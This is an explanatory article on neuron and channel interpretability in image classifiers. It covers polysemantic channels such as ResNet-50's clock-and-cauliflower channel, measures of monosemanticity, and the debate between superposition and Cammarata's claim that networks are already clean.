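Suppose someone names channel 2 "cauliflower" after looking at its top-activating photographs. On a photograph that shows only a digital clock, the channel still contributes 1.2, and setting it to zero lowers the logit from 3.1 to 1.9. But it is false that cauliflower contributed 1.2, because the photograph contains no cauliflower.

Renaming the channel "clock face" corrects the label for this photograph, but the reported contribution may still be wrong. If channel 1 also responds to clock faces, the concept contributed 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6, three times the reported figure. This is also more than the whole logit, because channel 3 subtracts 0.5.

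In the image of the kitchen counter with a clock on the left and a cauliflower on the right, channel 2's contribution is the sum of 0.3 from the left half and 0.9 from the right. If channel 1 responds only to the clock, its contribution of 2.4 belongs to the clock too, so the clock contributed 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7 and the cauliflower 0.9.

This division works because the two objects are in different places. If both affect the same neuron, and it computes something like $\max(0,\,u+v-1)$, their shares again depend on a rule for splitting credit. Hesse and colleagues showed that a channel can also be active partly because something is missing, and then no object in the photograph accounts for the whole activation.

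### How often real channels break them

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measured how well labels account for channel activations in the last layer of a ResNet18. With Network Dissection's labels, an average of 14% of a channel's strongest activations fell on the concept it was named after. Formulas that combine three concepts raised this to 15%. Some of the rest probably fell just beside the object, or on things the dataset doesn't label, but 14% is a weak basis for assuming that the named concept activated the channel.

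They also hid everything in each image except the named concept and compared the channel's activations before and after. With Network Dissection's labels, the average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same pattern. So the surroundings usually affect the channel too, although some of the change may come from feeding the network images with most of their content hidden.

The third premise fails for common concepts. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred channels related to dogs, so the contribution of any one of them can be much smaller than that of the dog concept as a whole. Adding up the contributions of all channels with similar labels isn't always right either. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra stripes and boarfish stripes have similar meanings but may play very different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals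 apart.

### Do the scores survive?

None of this changes the contribution scores, which are the same whether a channel responds to one concept or ten. Someone who only wants to know which channels to remove, or how far the logit will fall without them, can ignore the labels.

Polysemanticity can make attributions misleading. Suppose channel 2 adds 1.2 to the "digital clock" score on a photograph of a clock and also on a photograph of a cauliflower. Both attributions are correct, but in the first case the network has found evidence of a clock, and in the second it has raised the clock score for a vegetable. The attribution alone therefore doesn't show whether the channel is helping the network classify the photograph correctly. Averaging over many photographs makes this worse, because the average mixes both cases in unknown proportions.

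### What counts as polysemantic

By the usual definition, a polysemantic channel responds to two or more concepts that appear unrelated. Both halves of that definition need some care.

A channel responds to two concepts only if each can activate it without the other. If its reference images all show clocks on walls, the walls may be there by coincidence, and testing the channel on photographs of bare walls would show whether walls alone activate it. A channel may also need two things at once, in which case it responds to one narrow concept. Dreyer and colleagues describe a channel that seems to respond to long-furred animals on green grass.

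Two concepts are unrelated only if no single property explains the channel's responses to both. A property can cover both concepts without explaining the responses, as "kitchen" did for the toy channel, which stayed inactive for most kitchens.

Researchers have turned this definition into several tests, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Test for polysemanticity | Can miss a second concept if | Can report a false one if |
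|---|---|---|
| The reference images look unrelated to a person | one concept fills the display | the person overlooks what the images share |
| The reference images are far apart in an embedding space | one concept fills the set | they share a colour or texture that the embedding model largely ignores |
| One label predicts the activations poorly | the test images don't show the second concept | the label or the simulator is bad |
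| Different inputs drive the channel on different images | both concepts arrive through the same inputs | the network detects one concept in two ways |

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) scores labels by how well they predict a unit's activations in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. GPT-4o writes a label for each unit, a segmentation model marks the matching regions of an image with 1 and everything else with 0, and the score is the correlation between these marks and the real activations. Segmentation models are good at finding lamps but may be much worse at finding "vertical rails", which would make a unit that responds to rails look harder to explain than it is.

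The test based on inputs comes from *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), which reports a real channel like the toy one. Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and the inputs that drive it for the two classes have a cosine similarity of only 0.47.

### Putting a number on it

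There is no agreed way to measure monosemanticity. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, and Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, say so and then use their own measures.

Most measures start from embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues start from the vectors $v_i$ that SemanticLens computes for a channel's $n$ reference images, and define the channel's clarity as the average similarity between them:

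$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

For polysemanticity, they sort the images into two clusters, add up the vectors in each cluster, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. Suppose two pictures of the same thing have a similarity of 0.8 and two pictures of different things 0.2. With 30 reference images, the measures give roughly:

| Reference images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
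|---|---|---|
| 30 cauliflowers | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 28 cauliflowers and 2 clocks | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 15 cauliflowers and 15 clocks | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 30 different things | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The two clocks barely affect the clarity score, whereas the polysemanticity measure detects them if the clustering puts them in their own group. But the polysemanticity measure fails on the last row. A channel that responds to 30 different things gets a low score because any two halves of a very mixed set look alike on average. It therefore makes sense to read the two scores together. In studies with more than 200 participants, Dreyer and colleagues found correlations above 0.74 between their measures and people's judgements.

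*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models, but compares text descriptions. It writes several for each unit and scores how much they differ.

#### Weighting by activation

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit using all pairs of images in a dataset, rather than a fixed number of reference images. Its MonoSemanticity score rescales the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, then averages the similarity over all pairs, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations. In a study, 71 people saw the top images of two units and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time. When the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, the match rate was 55.7%, not much better than guessing.

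The paper compares the original neurons of CLIP's image encoder with the units of sparse autoencoders trained on them. The best original neurons scored 0.01, while the best units of one standard autoencoder scored 0.57 or more. This gap probably exaggerates the difference, because CLIP's neurons can be negative and rescaling therefore moves an activation of zero to somewhere near the middle of the range. If a neuron reaches +5 on 1% of images, −5 on another 1%, and stays near 0 on the rest, the inactive images have a value of about 0.5 after rescaling, and pairs of images at +5 carry only 0.04% of the total weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of the whole dataset, even if every image at +5 shows a koala. A channel that follows a ReLU and is inactive on most images avoids this problem, because those images keep a value of zero and get no weight.

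#### Where the measures disagree

A score based on embeddings also depends on the embedding model. Filus and Pokuciński calculated the MonoSemanticity score of the same autoencoder units with three different encoders. CLIP consistently gave the highest scores, and DINOv3, a model trained on images alone, gave the lowest. This is because CLIP places all images fairly close together. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, so a score of 0.5 would be unremarkable with CLIP but very high with DINOv3.

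Their own measure needs no outside encoder. For each unit, it takes pairs of images that activate the unit and compares the sets $A$ and $B$ of all the units active on each image:

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+|A\setminus B|+|B\setminus A|}.$$

If two images share six active units and each has two more of its own, the value is 6/10. The unit's score is the average over many pairs. The idea is that a "bird wings" unit will usually be active alongside "beak" and "feathers", while a polysemantic unit will be active alongside different units from image to image.

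On autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the new measure and the MonoSemanticity score had correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings, but they can still rank individual units differently. One unit responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both, and slightly higher for the second. The new measure was 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second, which fits the pictures better. However, the new measure can make a unit that responds to a single concept look polysemantic. A unit that responds to red, for example, would be active on strawberries, ambulances and hens, whose other active units have little in common. These results come from autoencoder units and may not carry over to the channels of a ResNet.

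#### Counting descriptions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study ordinary ResNet channels in *CoE*. GPT-4o writes three short descriptions for each of a channel's 15 reference crops, and another model merges those with the same meaning. *CoE* reports an average of 13 distinct descriptions per channel in ResNet152. These don't necessarily indicate extreme polysemanticity, because distinct descriptions can be related, as when "shark", "water" and "blue" all describe one photograph.

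The score is the entropy of the descriptions' frequencies, scaled to a maximum of 1. It is high when many descriptions are about equally common. By this formula, a channel whose 15 crops all had the same three descriptions would score about 0.70, and a channel whose crops were split almost equally between two such sets would score about 0.85. The score matched people's judgments on 75% of 300 pairs of channels.

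Yu and colleagues also try to supply the missing premise about the individual photograph. A language model reads a caption of the photograph and picks whichever of the channel's descriptions fits best. This raised people's ratings of the explanations from 3.34 to 5.04 out of 6. But the language model never checks what activated the channel. It picks a description that suits the scene, which people naturally find more convincing. If the caption left out a watermark, the explanation would probably leave it out too.

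In one of the paper's examples, the network classified a tench, a kind of fish, as "mosquito net". The explanation attributes the error to channel 697, which it labels "net". This appears to be the channel the paper uses elsewhere to illustrate high polysemanticity, with a score of 0.95. "Net" may be the right interpretation for this photograph, but the caption can't confirm it.

### Shared shapes, textures and categories

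Many channels don't clearly represent either one concept or two. Dreyer and colleagues found a channel in one ResNet-50 that helps detect both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a white, mop-like coat. A more thoroughly trained version of the network had a separate concept for the dog.

The first network's channel responds to one kind of appearance, thick white strands, but it is polysemantic if we classify what it responds to by object, since dogs and mops have little to do with each other. Describing the channel by appearance is better for explaining a prediction, because "white strands contributed *r*" can be true of both photographs, while "mop contributed *r*" is false whenever the photograph shows a dog.

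The same reasoning applies to the channel that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes because they all have vertical rails. But people are good at inventing similarities, so a proposed common property should have to pass an experiment. If the channel responds to rails, it should activate for a fence that has nothing else in common with a bus, and not for a bus without rails. Similarly, if the toy channel responds to clocks and cauliflowers because both are "bright shapes on a dark background", it should also activate for white plates on a dark table.

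Broad categories need the same check. A channel that responds to twenty breeds of dog represents the single concept "dog" if it responds to other breeds as well. If it responds only to spaniels and huskies, "dog" is too broad, even though those breeds are closely related.

### Activation ranges within one channel

A channel may respond strongly to one concept and weakly to another. For example, Oikarinen and Weng found a channel that responds strongly to snow and skiing and weakly to dog-like animals.

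La Rosa and colleagues examined this by sorting each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and finding a separate formula to label each. In ResNet18, 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the next weakest had labels like "black OR blue OR grey". Every range in an untrained network also had labels of this kind, so the method produces such labels when activations follow no concept. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes activations with these labels as less important than the others.

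Weak activations can add up across positions. Global average pooling gives the same result for an activation of 0.2 at all 49 positions as for a single activation of 9.8. A channel could therefore contribute substantially to a score without responding to any concept a person could name.

Stronger activation ranges have recognisable labels, which may or may not be related. One channel responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose, while another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 channels by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found by looking only at the strongest activations. Part of this increase comes from a stricter standard, under which a channel counted as monosemantic only if the labels for all its ranges were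 related. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective and offer the numbers as an indication.

#### Reading the concept from the strength

If each concept had its own range, a neuron's activation would show which concept was present. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in language models. For neurons that matter most to a concept, the activations for each concept form a bell curve, and the curves overlap little. The paper assigns each concept the range $\mu\pm\tau\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations and $\tau$ sets the width. Suppressing a neuron only within one concept's range reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with switching the neuron off.

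The toy channel has an average activation of about 6 on cauliflowers and 4 on clocks. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for both and $\tau$ is 2, the ranges are 5 to 7 for cauliflowers and 3 to 5 for clocks, and an activation of 4.2 indicates a clock. If the standard deviation is 1, the ranges are 4 to 8 and 2 to 6, and 4.2 could come from either.

Images make this harder, because a concept can be small, blurred or half hidden. A cauliflower behind a bowl may well activate the channel as much as a clock in full view. Haider and colleagues also found considerable overlap in early layers and in less important neurons, and they didn't test image classifiers.

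#### Positive and negative sides

In most of the networks discussed here, a ReLU passes on only a channel's positive activations. In layers without a ReLU, a channel can represent one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. La Rosa and colleagues studied such a layer in DenseNet161, another image classifier, and found that the middle range of activations, near zero, lacked a specific concept in 95% of channels, compared with only 5% for the most negative and most positive ranges.

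A channel whose positive and negative activations represent different concepts needs a label for each. If its weight for "digital clock" is 1.5 and its mean activation is −0.8, it contributes −1.2 to that class's score. Labeling the channel from the images with its most positive activations would attribute this contribution to a concept that may not be in the photograph. Pooling can also cancel positive activations against negative ones, leaving a contribution close to zero even though both concepts are present.

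### A fact about the network or about our words

Whether a channel responds to "one concept" seems to depend on both the network and the person describing it, and there are reasonable arguments for giving priority to either.

A comment under the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that a unit can seem polysemantic because the observer lacks a word for what it computes. For example, someone who has never heard of entropy might see a unit that tracks it become more active both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and conclude that the unit is polysemantic, even though it computes one quantity.

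A shared word can also lead people to group things that look nothing alike. Xu and colleagues found units in LLaVA that respond both to pictures of doughnuts and to text about doughnuts, and most people would call that one concept. Based on work with Inception-v3, *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) suggests that it may help to think of concepts as varying continuously instead of belonging to separate neurons. If so, the number of concepts in a channel depends partly on where people set the boundaries between concepts.

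However, some differences exist regardless of what people call them. For example, channel 1660 receives its activation from largely different channels when the image shows a clock than when it shows a cauliflower.

Dravid and colleagues offer another kind of evidence from "Rosetta Neurons", units whose activations match those of a unit in a separately trained model. They used GPT-5.4 to classify a unit as monosemantic if the 20 images that most activated it showed a single visual feature. In larger models, more of the Rosetta Neurons were classified as monosemantic, and fewer of the other units were. The same units wouldn't keep appearing in separate models if their boundaries were only a matter of vocabulary. But the number of Rosetta Neurons grew more slowly than model size, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about four times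 as many Rosetta Neurons. These were vision transformers, so the trend may differ in convolutional networks.

Even the test based on inputs relies partly on words. Similarity comes in degrees, so the test needs a cut-off. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues chose 0.5 by hand, after checking that almost all pairs of classes with similarity below it were also far apart in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

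The network's side of the question matters more for explaining a prediction. People can invent a word for the white strands that appear on both dogs and mops, and "white strands contributed 1.2" will then be informative about either photograph. They could also invent a word for "clock or cauliflower". Every explanation of channel 2 that used it would be true, but readers wouldn't know which of the two the network had responded to.

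## Why one channel responds to unrelated things

Researchers disagree about where mixed channels come from. One theory is that a network with too few channels packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Another is that the concepts only look unrelated, because people have overlooked a property they share. A channel that detects one overlooked property only needs a better label, but if it really holds two unrelated concepts, someone has to separate them before its contribution to a prediction explains much.

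### The cat-and-car channel

The best-known mixed channel is 4e:55, which is channel 55 in 4e, a late layer of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures optimised to activate the channel seemed to show these as separate patterns rather than one subtle pattern common to all of them. Many people concluded, as the introductory site AISafety.info does, that cats and cars share no relevant feature as far as anyone can tell, and that the channel just happened to acquire both.

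The other evidence was a circuit, a small group of channels and the weights connecting them. Olah and colleagues found a channel that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. That channel connects strongly to several channels in the next layer that looked like dog detectors. The network had already learned to detect cars separately, so the mixing couldn't come from a failure to tell cars from dogs. The researchers suggested that the next layer stores "car" as a pattern across the dog channels, from which later layers can still recover it, and called this superposition.

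If they were right, a list of the main contributors to a "sports car" score could include several dog channels, even if the attribution method made no mistake.

### More features than channels

Elhage, Hume and colleagues developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. A layer with two channels can represent two features without confusion by giving each its own channel. To see how it could hold three, suppose "cat", "boat" and "car" produce these activations in the two channels:

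$$f_1=(1,0)\ \text{(cat)},\qquad f_2=(0,1)\ \text{(boat)},\qquad f_3=(1,1)\ \text{(car)}.$$

One channel responds to cats and cars and another to boats and cars, so both are polysemantic. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cars by computing $\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-1)$ from the two activations.

| Objects in the image | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Output of the car neuron | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
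| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and boat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The neuron responds correctly whenever an object appears alone. But a cat and a boat together produce the same activations as a car, so the neuron responds as if a car were present.

How much this matters depends on how often the objects appear. Suppose each appears independently in a share $p$ of the images. A false alarm requires a cat and a boat but no car, which happens in a share $p^2(1-p)$. If $p=0.5$, 10,000 images include 5,000 with a car and 1,250 false alarms. If $p=0.01$, they include 100 with a car and about one false alarm. Researchers call a feature sparse if it rarely appears, and superposition causes few false alarms when features are sparse.

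Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn this arrangement by itself. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild the features from those numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. These features were abstract numbers, so the experiment shows that superposition is possible but not that InceptionV1 uses it.

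A mixed channel isn't proof of superposition either. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes a channel responding to several things from superposition, which is one possible explanation. In a layer without a ReLU, for example, "cat" could be (1, 1) and "car" (1, −1). The first channel responds to both, but this isn't superposition because the layer holds only two features in two channels. A later neuron can recover each feature exactly from the sum or the difference of the activations, even when both objects are present.

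More direct evidence comes from methods that look for features spread across channels. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of the network's early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic channels into units with more consistent responses and revealed curve detectors for orientations that had no dedicated channel.

The extra curve detectors are weaker evidence for packing than the polysemantic channels that the autoencoders split. A curve halfway between two orientations would naturally activate the channels for both, and those channels respond to closely related things. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of the same network, concluded that the curve channels aren't polysemantic and that any second function would have to be rare. Even for the polysemantic channels, some of the splitting may not reflect packing, because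 a method with more units than channels can also split a single concept into finer ones.

### Sharing by accident

Superposition attributes mixing to a shortage of channels. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that mixing can also occur when there are plenty of channels. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

Because training starts from random weights, two unrelated features may by chance both start with a slightly stronger connection to one channel than to any other. Some forms of training, such as those that penalize total activation, push each feature to rely on a single channel, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start. The two features then end up in the same channel, even though other channels are unused.

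If $n$ features each settle at random on one of $m$ channels, the expected number of pairs that share a channel is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

If 500 features were each assigned independently and at random to one of ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels, about 61 pairs of features would share a channel, even though more than three quarters of the channels would have no feature. Doubling the number of channels would only halve the number of pairs. Real training may not assign features independently, and the experiments used small artificial networks. Still, researchers can't infer a shortage of channels just from finding one that responds to unrelated features.

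### A shape that cats and cars share

Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original examples, had helped to attribute them to superposition. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blamed architectural problems that made the late layers overflow, and interpretability tools that made those layers look messier than they were. He called the essay informal and presented its thesis as a working hypothesis.

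Nick Cammarata reinterprets channel 4e:55 as detecting a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, lists a fox's pointed face, flames, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat among the things that activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The article also explains how the earlier pictures could have misled people. Optimising a picture for the highest activation can add unnecessary details. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur may appear even if the channel only needs the outline. Cammarata's team constrained the optimisation to stay close to the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses the channel as well as what activates it. It is reasonable to suspect the older pictures, because Geirhos and colleagues had already found that optimised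 pictures and photographs activate different channels through much of InceptionV1.

Flames and water jets are good tests of the new label because they have little in common with cats or cars except the shape. But they only show that some V shapes activate the channel. The label also has to predict which V shapes activate it and how strongly, and account for the cat legs in the original description. A pair of legs can form an upside-down V, but people easily find such similarities once they are looking for them.

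The suppressing images need more caution because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU. A wheel that pushes the channel to −5 and a blank wall that leaves it at −0.1 both produce an output of 0, so the layers above receive the same value for both. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this problem for all images chosen to suppress a unit. It proposes studying images that activate and suppress a unit at the same time, because suppression then lowers an output that would otherwise be positive. If adding a round outline to a V shape reduced the activation of 4e:55, that would be better evidence of suppression than the most negative images alone.

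#### The dog channels

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit. According to Leiphone, his team traced gradients through it and ablated connections, and concluded that the "dog" channels detect objects that face the camera and look the same on the left and right. Dogs in photographs often fit this description, as do the fronts of cars. The optimised pictures showed dogs because the training data contained far more dogs than cars. Under this interpretation, a connection from the car channel to these channels is as unsurprising as one from a wheel channel to a car channel.

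The essay's stronger argument is about later neurons. In the toy example, superposition requires a later neuron that reads the two channels together and recovers "car". Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the supposed car pattern this way, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

This is serious evidence against the original example, because a pattern that no later neuron uses doesn't serve the function that superposition was supposed to explain. It doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere in the network. But researchers had treated the circuit as a model case, and without it the evidence for superposition in image classifiers is much weaker.

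### Architecture, size and a squeezed layer

The essay's broadest result comes from changing the network. When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they found almost no channels they could interpret. Cammarata trained a version with ordinary architectural improvements of the kind that help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. In the last layer of this version, he found 99–100% of the channels easy to interpret. (Leiphone instead links the figure to newer designs such as ConvNeXt.)

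This is a better test than comparing unrelated networks. If a lack of channels had caused the mixing, a change that added no channels shouldn't have removed it. The result can't rule out superposition completely, because a better architecture may also use the same channels more efficiently. But the result is hard to explain if a network of this size has to pack unrelated features into the same channel.

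Earlier measurements seem to contradict it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understood newer networks no better than the original InceptionV1, and understood ConvNeXt slightly less well. InceptionV1 also had the highest automated score.

The conflict may come partly from how the tests are scored. The automated score measures whether a channel's images look alike, so a channel that consistently detects V shapes could score poorly because its images show things as different as a cat, a flame and a fireboat. The score was also an average over many layers, while the 99–100% figure is for one layer. Even so, if people have difficulty predicting what activates a channel, their understanding of it is limited. "Easy to interpret" should therefore include being able to make such predictions. Otherwise, it may just mean that someone found a plausible description.

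Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, even though ResNet-50 is newer than InceptionV1 and has shortcut connections. This is also evidence against the idea that better architectures remove mixing, but one example doesn't refute a claim about the percentage of channels that are interpretable. If 99% of ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels were easy to interpret, about 20 would still be hard to interpret.

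#### What happens with less room

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. One channel in a small version might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate channels for specific kinds. On this account, a network that is too small groups related things more coarsely instead of combining unrelated things in one channel.

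Dravid and colleagues found that as vision transformers grew, the units that recurred in separately trained models became more monosemantic, but the other units became less so. Their networks and test differ from Cammarata's, so both results could be right. Still, Dravid's result makes it risky to assume that extra capacity makes every channel more specific.

Leiphone describes a more extreme test of the shortage theory. Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 channels to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connection bypasses this layer, so everything the later layers receive passes through those 10 channels. All 10 remained readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing about ten channels that had each detected a curve at a different angle. Two others responded to round shapes.

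The choice of layer weakens this result as evidence against superposition. Layer 3b comes early in the network, and many of its features, such as edges and curves, appear in almost every photograph. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a network with frequent features kept the most important ones and dropped the rest, and superposition became worthwhile only when features were rare. So both theories may predict readable channels in a squeezed early layer. Repeating the test in a late layer would be more informative, because features there, such as "clock face" and "florets", are absent from most images.

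Leiphone also reports that the units found by sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original channels. If so, some of the hidden features these methods seem to reveal could be products of the method. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reached the opposite conclusion about some of the channels it examined, so comparing both sets of units on the same layer and images would be useful.

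### How a channel could grow to cover several things

A shared shape can't explain every mixed channel. For many of the others, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a channel first learns to detect one thing, then also something related to it, then something related to that. After several steps, the first and last things may have nothing in common.

His clearest example comes from a language model. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well think the network had combined unrelated text at random.

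Leiphone gives the example of a channel that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers. It could come to respond to other yellow things because of their colour and to round things because of their shape. Through photographs of flower fields, it could also come to respond to the dogs that run in them, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense on its own, even though dogs and broccoli share no obvious property.

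A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a chain that a researcher invents after seeing the final channel explains nothing. The evidence has to come from versions of the network saved during training, which show whether the channel responded to the intermediate concepts first. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture and followed the least readable channels he could find through training. He reports that they came to respond to concepts related to the ones they already detected.

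Zimmermann and colleagues found that ResNet-50's channels became harder to understand after the first pass through the training data. This partly fits this picture, since channels that start simple and later respond to more things would produce the decline, but so would a network that packs in more features as it learns them.

The inputs to channel 1660 also don't show whether it holds two packed concepts or one concept with a new branch. Largely different channels drive it on clocks and on cauliflowers, as one would expect with two packed concepts, but a new branch may also need new inputs. For example, a neuron that has learned "do it yourself" can't be relying only on the inputs that detect "iy".

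Recursive generalisation would also leave much of the attribution problem unsolved. A channel that turns out to detect V shapes needs only a new label. But suppose the flower channel contributes 1.2 to a prediction on a photograph of a dog. Calling it a "yellow flower" channel would mislead people, even if we knew exactly how it came to respond to dogs. They would still need to know which branch was active on this photograph.

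### Objections to the essay

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than a hunch and said it leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public a false impression of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the most advanced models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

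Hilton's estimate concerns the most advanced models, so it doesn't contradict the claims about InceptionV1. It is also compatible with a high share of readable neurons, because people can label every neuron correctly and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Potts's criticism applies to the whole essay and is too harsh on the vision work, which includes experiments that others can repeat, such as retraining a network at the same size.

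Nanda made this complaint in an argument mainly about language models, but it also identifies a weakness in the vision claims. Labels such as "curves and rings" or "round things" are readable partly because they are so broad, and almost any channel becomes readable if its label can be vague enough. A percentage of readable channels is much more informative when it comes with a measure of how well the labels predict activations, including weak ones, on new images. Cammarata acknowledges that such percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and he advises against relying too much on a single score.

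There is more evidence from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), finds that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases.

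Other work challenges or qualifies these results. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 models needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so an explanation of a larger model has to cover many more of them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition in transformers occurs in the stream of activations passed between layers, not in the neurons, because interference would create too much noise if every part of the network used superposition.

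These results don't carry over directly to image classifiers. Linsefors's argument depends on a clear division between computing features and passing them on to later layers, but a convolutional classifier such as ResNet-50 uses the same channels for both.

### Scene content in every channel

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (April 2026) suggests that channels in image classifiers are less separate than any list of single concepts implies. The method sends one channel's activations on a photograph backwards through the network's derivatives to the pixels, producing a picture for that channel. It trains small correction steps to rescale the signal along the way so that the pictures for all the channels, weighted by activation, add up to the original photograph.

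One might expect the picture for a "snout" channel to show mostly a snout. But in the last stage of four classifiers, each channel's picture kept the layout of the whole scene. The channels differed in texture, colour and the regions they emphasised. The study calls this shared-scene superposition and writes the picture $V_i$ for channel $i$ as

$$V_i=C_iB+\delta_i,$$

where $B$ is the scene that all channels share, $C_i$ is how strongly it appears in channel $i$, and $\delta_i$ is what distinguishes that channel from the others. The largest shared component accounted for an average of 77.4% of the pictures' energy, or summed squared pixel values, in a ConvNeXt trained on birds. In a ResNet-50 trained on pets, it accounted for 95.9%.

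To get a picture for a class, the method adds up the channel pictures with the classifier's own weights $w_i$:

$$\sum_i w_iV_i=B\sum_i w_iC_i+\sum_i w_i\delta_i.$$

The channels with positive weights and those with negative weights both give a picture of the whole scene. Adding the two weighted pictures cancels much of what they share, so the object stands out. Suppose one channel has a value of 1.0 in the background and 1.2 on a bird, while another has 1.0 and 0.8. With weights of +1 and −1, the background sums to 0 and the bird to 0.4.

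If classifiers work this way, a large positive contribution from one channel may partly reflect scene content that another channel's negative contribution cancels. It would then be a mistake to read the top few contributors as separate pieces of evidence for the bird.

The pictures may exaggerate how much of the scene each channel carries, because the method trains its correction steps to rebuild the whole photograph. In one control, the researcher added a mild penalty that favoured more concentrated pictures. The reconstructions stayed about as accurate, but the energy covered less of the image, so the spread depends partly on the training objective. Untrained correction steps also gave widely spread pictures, though these reconstructed the photograph poorly.

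Removing channels gives evidence that depends less on how the pictures look. The study ranked channels by how much of their energy fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of them and measured the average probability of "Birman" on other photographs of the breed. The average was 0.61 when the most tail-focused channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 when the order was random. The channels therefore have different roles, although the network can still recognise the breed without most of them.

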